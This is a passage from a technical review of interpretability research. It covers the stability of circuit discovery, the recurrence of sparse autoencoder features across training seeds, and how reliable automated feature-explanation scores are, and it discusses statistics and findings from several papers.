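An edge stays if its whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold on the same side as its mean. σ already estimates the standard error of the score, so a 95% interval would normally be μ ± 1.96σ. The published interval also divides σ by √τ, which gives the uncertainty about the average of the bootstrap runs. That uncertainty shrinks toward zero with more runs on the same data. With τ = 10, the published interval is about a third as wide as it should be and, if the scores are roughly normal, contains the population mean a little under half the time.

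Suppose an edge has μ = 1 and σ = 0.8. The published formula gives an interval of 0.50 to 1.50, so the edge looks clearly positive. The usual interval is −0.57 to 2.57, so the edge could be positive or negative.

The filter may still be useful for building circuits, even if its "95%" is not a calibrated confidence. Nikankin and colleagues tested it with two measures from a public benchmark. The first is higher for circuits that contain edges that help with the task, and the second measures how closely a circuit's performance follows the full model's. On validation data, the filter improved the first measure in all six combinations of model and task. It worsened the second, for which lower is better, in four of them, in one case from 0.025 to 0.285. Which edges to keep therefore depends on whether the user wants a circuit that does the task well or one that behaves like the model.

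### Different circuits that do the same work

Low overlap would matter less if the differing circuits all performed the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. They studied five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task in which the model sees a series of words, then the start of the same series, and must supply the next word. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed condition, and extracted three circuits per condition from each model. They tested each edge by intervention instead of using the gradient shortcut.

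Circuits from the same band overlapped by an average of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest, but they were largely interchangeable. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band.

To test whether they could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Direct interventions confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of these models, and the circuit analysis also detected the difference. This makes redundancy a convincing explanation for the copying task. Méloux and colleagues accept that instability may reflect either non-identifiability or noise that better methods could reduce.

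However, an overseer who keeps only the edges that always recur can lose much of a circuit's accuracy. Edges found in all five conditions recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Most of the remaining accuracy came from edges that appeared in most conditions but not all. Taking a majority vote over the three extractions raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, so voting seems a better summary than strict agreement. *Seeing Through Circuits* reports that edges in vision transformers also vary in how reliably they recur, with 34.5% appearing in at least 90% of runs.

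Variation can also mean that the model uses several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) objects that the standard procedure never checks whether a model processes all of a task's prompts in the same way. Suppose an edge has an effect of 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the others. Its average effect and standard deviation are both 0.5, so it looks noisy, although its effect is constant within each group. Each bootstrap sample from the whole dataset mixes the two groups, but comparing exact effects across kinds of prompt would reveal the split.

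Errors on individual prompts are a less reliable guide. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a measure of the mismatch between the circuit and the model on one agreement prompt. It was 0.267 when the circuit had 31 edges, but jumped to around 80 when the circuit grew. The paper concludes that bad scores on single prompts typically come from how this measure interacts with the edge scores, not from missing important edges.

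### How often an edge recurs and whether it matters

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a collection of bootstrap circuits is a first approximation to a probability distribution over circuits. However, an edge that appears in 90% of them is not necessarily 90% likely to matter. When the researchers varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the greater-than task from GPT-2, the most frequent edge appeared in 91.5% of them, and only seven edges appeared in more than 70%.

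These frequencies depend on the search as well as the model. In the two-pathway network, a search that always tries A first would select A in every resample, while one that keeps whichever pathway scores higher would select each about half the time.

A biased score can also exclude an important component from every resample. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes an attention head in GPT-2 that ranks 7th by exact intervention on the indirect-object task. The gradient shortcut underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so a circuit of the top 20 heads left it out. If the shortcut makes the same error on most prompts, more bootstrap datasets will make the omission look more certain. A correction that accounts for the curvature of the metric recovered all 20 heads, while the ordinary shortcut recovered 95%. The improvements were mostly near the cutoff, where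 small errors can change whether a component is included.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared how often components recur across circuits with how important they are, using six tasks and five models. They found a circuit for each prompt, collected the components that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits, and switched these off. With EAP-IG, these recurring components made up a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit. But on a Boolean logic task, switching them off did little more damage than switching off random components of the same kinds. When the components were individual neurons, the recurring ones made up only about 4% of a typical circuit but were often important to the task.

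Recurring components may also be important to everything the model does. Switching off a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than switching off another task's circuit. The choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits for the same task from EAP-IG and a rival method overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. An auditor who relied on recurrence could therefore become very confident in a "deception circuit" that is needed for ordinary language.

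### Circuits that come with uncertainty

Some newer methods report how stable each part of a circuit is. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) scores each edge by the share of pruning settings that retain it. Edges that survive every setting form the core, others that survive at least half are "contingent", and the rest count as noise. If each setting is strictly looser than the last, the core is the circuit from the strictest one, so Parekh combines different values of two thresholds to obtain circuits that are not nested.

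The core seems to contain important components. On 20 short factual prompts, copying activations from the core's nodes into another run shifted the answer about three times as much as doing the same with an equal number of random nodes. But the rank correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of removing it was only 0.29. Parekh compares the score to a posterior probability but says it has no such formal meaning and does not control the false-discovery rate.

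Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a formal guarantee. Their procedure deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, finds a circuit on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. If a component appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, by a margin that allows for sampling error, the procedure certifies it as in. If it is absent equally consistently, the procedure certifies it as out, and otherwise it abstains. With 99.9% confidence, a certified decision would stay the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where:

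r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With the default settings for images, which delete 60% of the examples each time (p = 0.6) and require 95% agreement (τ = 0.95), r is 1. Deleting 90% of the examples and requiring 91% agreement would raise r to 5 but leave much less data for finding each circuit.

Abstaining made circuits smaller. On three language tasks in GPT-2, certified circuits used 38–75% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits and were equally accurate. The image results are harder to interpret. On a collection of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full network 7%. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that favoured that class regardless of the image would score well. A circuit that does so much better than the network is also a poor description of how the network handles those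 photographs.

The 99.9% figure describes how stable the decision is, not what role the component plays. If every photograph of a crocodile includes a riverbank, the procedure could certify a component that detects riverbanks.

Researchers could make recurrence more informative by calibrating it against interventions. They could remove a sample of edges one at a time and record whether performance on new prompts falls by more than a stated amount. They could then use these results to convert recurrence into the probability of such a fall, much as Platt scaling converts a probe's scores. Exact tests of this kind are feasible for a model as small as GPT-2. The probability would apply only to removing single edges, so it would miss pairs of edges that can compensate for each other's removal. If Parekh's correlation of 0.29 is typical, recurrence alone would not separate strong edges from weak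 ones very well, even after calibration.

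## Retraining sparse autoencoders to see which features recur

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on identical activations can learn different dictionaries of features because training starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features in one SAE had a counterpart in another. A label on a feature from a single SAE may therefore describe something that a second run would not learn.

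### Matching features between dictionaries

Features have no natural order, so researchers must first match the features in one dictionary to those in another. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly an activation turns the feature on, and a decoder vector, which is the direction the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method, to give each feature a unique partner so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. They did this separately for encoder and decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

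A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two matched directions may still differ considerably. But a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given one would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14.

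Without a threshold, the pairing would count poor matches. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B with SAEs trained on 500 million. For one SAE design trained on 5 million activations, 67% of features had the same partner in the encoder and decoder pairings, but only 2% also passed the threshold of 0.7. With 50 million activations, the figures were 83% and 29%. One pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 matched a feature for medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code. The SAEs trained on 50 million activations reconstructed almost as well as those trained on 500 million, so good reconstruction does not show that the features would stay the same with more data.

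Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in a smaller model, Pythia-160M, where two SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42% of them. When they trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Some of the unmatched features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a feature that does not recur is not necessarily noise.

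### A recurrence rate for each feature

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how often individual features recur. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. They then searched for each feature of one SAE in the other 95. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any decoder vector there. The share of the 95 SAEs in which a feature recurred is an estimate of its recurrence probability, the chance that a newly trained SAE would contain a similar feature.

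The average was about 0.75, but features clustered near the two extremes. About 52% recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable. About 10% recurred in at most 5% and are called unstable, and the remaining 38% fell in between. The average is not directly comparable with the 30% for Llama, because the Llama dictionaries were eight times as large and their features also had to match on their encoder vectors.

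According to labels written by a language model, unstable features often respond to fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable features more often respond to phrases and grammatical constructions, such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the labels for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. Given only the labels, GPT-5 sorted 88 of 100 features into the right group.

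To measure how much each group matters, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random features in that group from the SAE's output and fed the rebuilt activations back into GPT-2. Unstable features are active at 0.18% of positions and stable ones at 0.44%, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. Removing stable features still worsened both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions far more.

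This is good evidence that stable features matter more on ordinary text. It is weaker evidence for ignoring unstable features in an audit, because the measure averages over all the text. A feature active only on a rare kind of dangerous request would hardly affect that average, even if it mattered a lot for those requests.

### Why the plane can be certain when its axes are arbitrary

A feature may fail to recur because different runs describe the same part of the activation space with different directions. Suppose the activations for some group of inputs vary only within a plane. SAE features can only add positive amounts of their directions, so an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point in the plane. One run might use directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might use 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can describe every point exactly, but each direction in the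 first set is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the second. That is a cosine of 0.5, so no feature recurs at a threshold of 0.7.

A researcher who compared these runs could be almost certain about the plane but have no reason to prefer either set of axes, and more runs would not provide one. If each run turned its axes by a random angle, any given direction would recur in about 76% of the other runs, because a difference of up to 46 degrees counts as a match. With a threshold of 0.9, it would recur in 43%. Neither figure is the probability that the direction is correct, because no direction in the plane is more correct than another. If the inputs cluster along a few lines in the plane, however, some directions are preferable, because an SAE that may use only a few features at a time does best with directions along those lines.

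Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial activations built from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane, and these recurred only about 25% of the time, while the other 80 recurred in nearly every run.

In GPT-2, the unstable features also occupied a smaller region than the stable ones. Their effective number of dimensions was 59–65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for stable features. The region from one run described other runs' unstable features well, though some of this overlap would arise by chance, because a region with more than 450 of the 768 dimensions covers a large part of any set of directions. A classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable directions worked almost equally well on another run's, which is better evidence that the region is specific. The researchers acknowledge that this does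 not prove every unstable feature arises in this way.

When researchers intervene on a model, deleting everything in the plane is the same operation whichever SAE they use, but deleting one axis depends on the seed. A tool could therefore report high confidence in a claim about the whole plane and much lower confidence in a claim about one labelled direction within it.

### How many retrainings are enough

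Few researchers can train 96 SAEs for every model they study. To see what a smaller number can show, suppose that every recurrence probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. If a feature then recurs in all of n retrainings, its recurrence probability p has a Beta(n + 1, 1) distribution. The chance that p is below some value x is x^(n+1), so p exceeds the following bound with 95% probability:

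lower bound = 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

| Retrainings, all with a match | Mean of p | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 28 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

A feature that recurs in two out of two retrainings could easily be missing from half of all runs. Raising the lower bound on its recurrence probability to 0.95 takes 58 matches without a failure. By the same calculation, a feature missing from all eight retrainings could still have a recurrence probability as high as 0.28.

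The uniform prior is too cautious if most features are known to be either very stable or very unstable. Suppose, to simplify the GPT-2 results, that 52% of features recur 99% of the time, 38% recur 60% of the time and 10% recur 2% of the time. Two matches then raise the probability that a feature belongs to the most stable group from 52% to 79%. This estimate assumes that the new model and SAE resemble the ones used to set the prior.

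These figures also cover only one source of variation, because Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, gave every run the same data in the same order. A lower bound of 0.97 applies only to another run with that data and order, and the recurrence rate may be lower if either changes.

### Predicting recurrence from one run

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to avoid most of the retraining. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M and labelled a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs, and unstable if it had a match in neither. They then trained a classifier to predict this label from six statistics that a single run provides:

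- how often the feature is active
- how strong it is when active
- how much the reconstruction worsens without it
- the length of its encoder vector
- the constant term in its encoder
- crowding, its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary

The classifier's AUROC was 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone. The researchers left out features that matched in only one of the two other runs, which probably made the task easier. A check with five runs instead of three gave slightly better results.

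Crowding was the best single predictor of stability, with an AUROC of 0.816, and crowded features were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because in the tabletop picture crowded regions leave more freedom to choose directions. A crowded feature might pass the threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart, so they compared when matched features were active. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and no more than 0.03 for the second-best, so most matches seem to be genuine.

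They also applied the classifier to other models. It measures each statistic in standard deviations from an average, and these can come either from Pythia-70M or from the new model:

| Model | AUROC when trained on the model's own labels | Transferred, with the new model's averages | Transferred, with Pythia-70M's averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.848 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.831 | 0.819 | 0.816 |
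| GPT-2 small | 0.823 | 0.772 | 0.414 |

The last result is worse than guessing. The effect on reconstruction varied 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M, so with the old averages it outweighed the other five statistics. Correcting this requires no retraining, because the averages do not depend on the stability labels. But someone who had trained only one SAE on GPT-2 would have had no labels with which to detect the failure.

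The classifier's output is not a calibrated probability either. Lim and colleagues trained it with equal total weight on the stable and unstable groups, although 76% of the labelled features were stable after a billion training tokens. If the classifier were otherwise accurate, an output of 0.5 would therefore mean roughly a 76% chance that a feature from that population is stable. After 50 million tokens, when only 15% were stable, the same output would mean about 15%. Retraining the new SAE a few times would supply the labels needed to correct this.

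### Ensembles and pooled dictionaries

A researcher can also combine several SAEs. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, tested two ways to do this. In "naive bagging", they trained eight SAEs from different starting weights and averaged the reconstructions, which is equivalent to joining the eight dictionaries. In "boosting", they trained each new SAE to reconstruct the error left by the earlier ones. They compared both methods with a single SAE that had as many features as all eight together. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest match in four repetitions of the whole procedure. On Gemma-2-2B, stability was 0.27 for the single large SAE, 0.63 for bagging and 0.58 for boosting.

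The figure for bagging partly reflects how this measure works. Four repetitions of bagging contain 32 separately trained SAEs, so each feature had 32 chances to be matched, while a feature of the large SAE had four. A feature that a single run produces 10% of the time would have a 97% chance of appearing in at least one of 32 runs. The joined dictionary also keeps both common and rare features without indicating which are which, so it gives no information about uncertainty. It can contain several copies of the same feature, and all of them must be removed to remove a concept.

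Gerasimov and colleagues used their recurrence rates to select features for a new SAE. They pooled the dictionaries of several SAEs, dropped near-duplicates, and initialized the new SAE with the 16,384 features that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. But some of the chosen features became less reproducible during this training, which suggests that directions with low recurrence can help with reconstruction. The method also removes rare features by design, including any an auditor might want.

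Archetypal SAEs tie every feature to typical points in the training data, which limits what each run can learn and is meant to make the features more stable. Researchers developed them for vision models, and Gerasimov and colleagues could not get them to reconstruct text activations well. Such constraints can also raise recurrence without providing evidence about the model. For example, if every run fixed its directions at the same random values, a variant of Korznikov and colleagues' sanity check, every feature would recur perfectly.

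### What a variational SAE is uncertain about

Variational SAEs come closest to a Bayesian SAE that gives a probability distribution after a single run, but they don't replace retraining. For every input, the encoder produces a mean and a variance for the strength of each feature. This distribution describes how active a feature is on one input, so it doesn't show whether another run would contain the feature.

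Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the distribution was of little use for its own purpose either. They studied SAEs that keep only the 256 strongest of 2,048 features, using a one-layer language model. The variational encoder adds random noise to the features' strengths before this selection. The smallest noise it allowed had a standard deviation of 0.05, but in an ordinary SAE of this kind the gap between the weakest feature kept and the strongest one dropped was typically 0.0001. Two passes over the same input therefore selected very different features. Their overlap (the Jaccard index used for circuits) was between 0.075 and 0.29, compared with 0.067 by chance. The noise also reduced the variance explained from 0.90 to between 0.25 and 0.75.

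Public implementations avoid this problem by fixing the variance and never sampling. Baker and Li show that the result is an ordinary SAE with an extra penalty on strong features. Such an SAE reports no uncertainty.

A distribution over whole dictionaries would be closer to what an overseer needs. Retraining is only a rough substitute because the share of runs that produce a feature depends on the starting weights and training algorithm, as well as on how well the feature fits the data.

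### Noise in the benchmarks

Benchmark scores used to compare SAEs also vary with the random seed used in the evaluation. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the standard suite, SAEBench, five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only that seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single scores must differ by about 3.93 × s for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The factor is 2.78, the usual multiplier when a standard deviation is estimated from five runs, times the square root of 2, because both scores are noisy.

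These thresholds provide a rough check on Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison between their pooled dictionary and an ordinary SAE:

| Measure | Smallest reliable difference | Pooled minus ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.035 | +0.017 |
| Score of automated labels | 0.016 | +0.032 |
| Removing a misleading cue from a classifier | 0.031 | −0.011 |
| Disrupting one category without affecting others | 0.083 | −0.017 |

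Only the difference in label scores exceeds its threshold. The check is approximate because the thresholds come from a different SAE and, for the last two measures, from removing different numbers of features.

Differences between training runs also add noise. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish the variants. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who trained each variant once would have picked the best one largely by luck.

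Chanin also used artificial activations with known features to test whether the measures track an SAE's quality. The measure based on removing a misleading cue ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. At its usual setting, the measure based on disrupting one category was essentially unrelated to how well an SAE had recovered the known features. Chanin recommends abandoning both. Gadgil and colleagues used the misleading-cue measure for one of their two main practical tests. Boosting outperformed the large SAE on that test, but the result is weak evidence that boosting produces a better dictionary.

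### Whether the model uses a recurring feature

A feature might recur because it plays a part in the model's computation, or because the training method favours features of that kind. The comparison between SAE designs shows that the method matters. All the SAEs in this table come from the same layer of GPT-2 and have about 60 features active at a time:

| How the SAE limits active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
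|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength (ReLU) | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| Learned threshold for each feature (JumpReLU) | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| Fixed number of active features (TopK) | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |

Every row uses the same model, so the model's use of features cannot explain the differences. Longer training does not remove them. In the TopK design, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

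When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed, although label scores could still be high, as Heap and colleagues had found. Recurrence therefore reflects something GPT-2 learned. The masking experiment also showed that GPT-2's predictions depend more on what stable features carry. But SAEs learn by reducing reconstruction error, so every run is likely to capture the directions that account for the most variance, whether or not later layers use each one as a separate unit. The masking experiment also removed features in large groups, so it is evidence about stable features as a class but only weak evidence about any particular one.

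Features that match in direction can still be active on different inputs. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a small network with known features and selected SAE features whose directions matched these with a cosine of at least 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matches were never active when the known feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one. One cause is that a network can store two features as opposite directions. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, so a single SAE feature could match both, although it was active for only one of them. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* also ignores the sign when it compares seeds, so its matches could have the same problem, while Gerasimov and colleagues keep the sign. Bal also examined a published SAE for GPT-2 and found the same failure in one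 of seven matches, which is too small a sample for a useful estimate of the rate.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a more direct test for image SAEs. The researchers remove a feature from one SAE, remove its match from an SAE trained with another seed, and compare the two changes in the model's output. The pair passes if the difference between the changes is small relative to the size of the first. A pass shows that the effect of removal does not depend on the seed. For someone who plans to delete a feature, this matters more than the angle between the two features' vectors. Because the test is relative, a pair can pass even when both effects are tiny, so any report of the result has to include the size of the effects.

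## How far the scores of automated explanations can be trusted

A feature has no label until someone works out what it responds to, even if it recurs in every retraining. An SAE can have more than a hundred thousand features, so researchers usually have one language model write the descriptions and another score them. The score is often the only indication of how far to trust a description.

### Four ways to score a description

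The method comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They worked at OpenAI and studied neurons, the individual units inside a network's layers, rather than SAE features. OpenAI published descriptions, written by GPT-4, of all 307,200 neurons they studied in a version of GPT-2. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the procedure:

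1. Run the model on 50,000 texts and record how active the neuron is on each token (a word or piece of a word).
2. Show the 20 texts with the strongest activity to an "explainer" model, which writes a short description.
3. Give the description to a "simulator" model, which predicts the neuron's activity on each token of some evaluation texts.
4. Compute the correlation between predicted and real activity.

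Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample would contain little activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of the neuron's strongest texts and random ones. Most scores were still low. The average in layer 10, for example, was 0.147.

Later researchers applied the method to SAE features and added other scores. Detection and fuzzing come from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). In each case a language model reads the description and performs a task:

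| Score | Task | Number reported |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how active the feature is on each token | Correlation with real activity, from −1 to 1 |
| Detection | Decide which whole texts activate the feature | AUROC, where 0.5 is chance |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens in a text fit the description | AUROC or accuracy, where 0.5 is chance |
| Purity | Rate how clearly each text expresses the described concept | Average precision, from 0 to 1 |

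To calculate purity, the researcher sorts the texts from strongest to weakest activation of the feature. At each text that fits the description, she notes the share of texts so far that fit. Purity is the average of these shares. If only the first and third texts fit, the purity is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. Heap and colleagues found that fuzzing scores were about as high for random networks as for trained ones.

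### Why a correlation of 0.6 is not a 60% chance

A correlation score does not distinguish a description that is too broad from one that is too narrow. In an example from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, a feature is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". A description that mentions just "stop" is too broad, and one that mentions only "don't stop" is too narrow.

Suppose a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and a text of 1,000 words contains "stop" 25 times, nine of them after one of those words. Given the broad description "stop", the simulator predicts activity on all 25, and the correlation with the real activity is 0.60. The description is still wrong, because the feature is inactive on 16 of them. If three of the nine follow "don't", the narrow description "stop after don't" scores 0.58 but misses the other six. The correlation measures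 how closely predicted and real activity move together, and it doesn't indicate how often descriptions with that score are right.

The score also depends on which texts are sampled. If the sample contained "stop" only after "don't" and "won't", the broad description would score a perfect 1.

Bills and colleagues' method includes a step called calibration, but there the word means rescaling. The simulator rates each token from 0 to 10, and the step fits a straight line that converts these ratings to the scale of the neuron's real activity. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, proves that this leaves the correlation unchanged as long as the line slopes upwards. Nobody has checked the converted ratings against how often descriptions are correct.

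### How much a score depends on the setup

Researchers use these scores to compare SAE designs and to choose features for closer study. Both uses assume that a feature would get a similar score from another team with equally reasonable settings. To test this, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B. They varied four choices, one at a time:

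- Corpus: mixed text, web pages, Wikipedia or computer code
- Draw: which 10 of the feature's 100 strongest texts a random sample contains (five samples)
- Explainer: Google's Gemini Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini
- Paraphrase: the original description or one of three rewordings

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

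ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much a single feature's score changes with the setup. An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score. At 0, a feature's score under one setup says nothing about its score under another, and estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then for Apertus:

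| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a description had little effect on its score, except in fuzzing. This result may understate the effect, because Gemini Flash both wrote the rewordings and scored them. Changing the sample of texts had a large effect. For one Pythia feature, the five samples gave almost identical descriptions, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

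The ICC also shows how much to discount a high score. If scores are roughly normal, a feature's expected score on a fresh draw is:

average score + ICC × (observed score − average score)

The average detection score on Pythia was about 0.62. With an ICC of 0.18, we would expect a feature that scored 0.75 on one draw to score only about 0.64 on the next. Averaging several draws helps, but it takes about 14 to raise the reliability of the average to 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues call good. With an ICC of 0, no number of draws would be enough.

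The simulation results need some caution. On Pythia, the average score over 239 features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If each feature had been sampled independently, these averages would have been within a few hundredths of each other, so something that affected all the features must have differed between draws. Such a shift lowers the ICC even if the features keep their order. The researchers also prompted the simulator for one number per text instead of one per token, which probably makes the correlation noisier than in the original method. Detection has neither problem, and its average hardly moved between draws, but its ICC was still only 0.18 and 0.07.

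The ranking of the features also changed. For simulation, detection and purity, top-ten lists from different draws overlapped about as little as two random lists from 250 features, which would share 0.4 features on average. An auditor who inspects only the ten best-explained features may therefore be seeing an almost arbitrary selection. After rewording, though, the simulation and detection lists on Apertus still shared about nine of their ten features.

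Low agreement between corpora is less worrying, because a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But the top-ten lists from mixed text and from web pages also overlapped less than expected by chance, even though the two kinds of text are similar.

Rewording badly affected only the fuzzing scores. They averaged only about 0.55 and varied little between features, which lowers the ICC. The result may reflect this version of fuzzing more than fuzzing in general, since the language-model scorers in Chen's data averaged 0.84.

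Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the four choices with the effect of SAE architecture, using three designs. On all four scores and both models, the choices together accounted for more variation than architecture did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for at least half of the variation and architecture for a few per cent. These shares are approximate, and the figures in the paper's text differ somewhat from those in its detailed results. The comparison also adds up four sources of variation and compares the total with one. For detection on Apertus, architecture accounted for 15% of the variation, close to the random draw's 17% and more than the explainer's 9%. Still, a small difference in score between two published SAEs is weak evidence if each team used its own texts and a single draw.

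The researchers recommend that anyone who publishes scores for automated explanations repeat the scoring with several draws, report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), and treat a value below 0.5 as a warning. Comparing the descriptions can't replace this check, because the descriptions stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot.

### Scoring without reading the description

A reliable score could still come from something other than the description. Chen looked for clues in the test items that would let someone answer correctly without reading the description.

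Chen's main data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features with their descriptions and scores. He took 500 random features of GPT-2 small and about 1,000 stored fuzzing runs. Each run normally has 20 texts that activate the feature and five that don't, all with some tokens marked. Neuronpedia cuts the activating texts to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activity, so that point is the ninth token in 91% of them. His rule was to answer "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked.

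He measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of activating texts accepted and the share of non-activating texts rejected. The rule scored 0.979, and the language models that had read the descriptions scored 0.838.

Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them using the version of the code he inferred it had used. If the marks in the non-activating texts were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880, which is not significantly better than the language models. A second rule, which uses only the number of marks and not their positions, scored 0.969. Non-activating texts averaged 3.6 marks and activating ones 1.9. Chen found similar clues in other scoring software. EleutherAI's current program always marks the same position in non-activating texts, and it reuses 10 of the 50 test examples that it showed to the explainer.

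This does not mean that the language models used the clues. The ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 items per scorer, and the models answered most of these correctly. This gives no evidence that they relied on the rule, but 16 items are too few to rule it out. Chen leaves open whether the number of marks influenced the models, since their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where the counting rule also did well.

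Chen trained a small model on the stored texts to predict where features were active. When it could read the features' descriptions, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.526 with the truth. When he trained it without the descriptions, the correlation was still 0.438, or 83% as high.

Chen proposes two conditions for treating a score as evidence about a description. The scorer must beat the best rule that ignores the description, and its score must fall to that rule's level or below when descriptions are shuffled between features. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks apply the same idea to probes.

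To see whether a scorer could meet these conditions, he cut windows of 64 tokens from ordinary web text for 49 of the features. The strongest activity could fall anywhere in a window, and about half of the windows were random text. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers. Its simulation score was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, compared with 0.194 and 0.019 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The best prediction that used only a token's position, and was the same for all features, scored 0.015.

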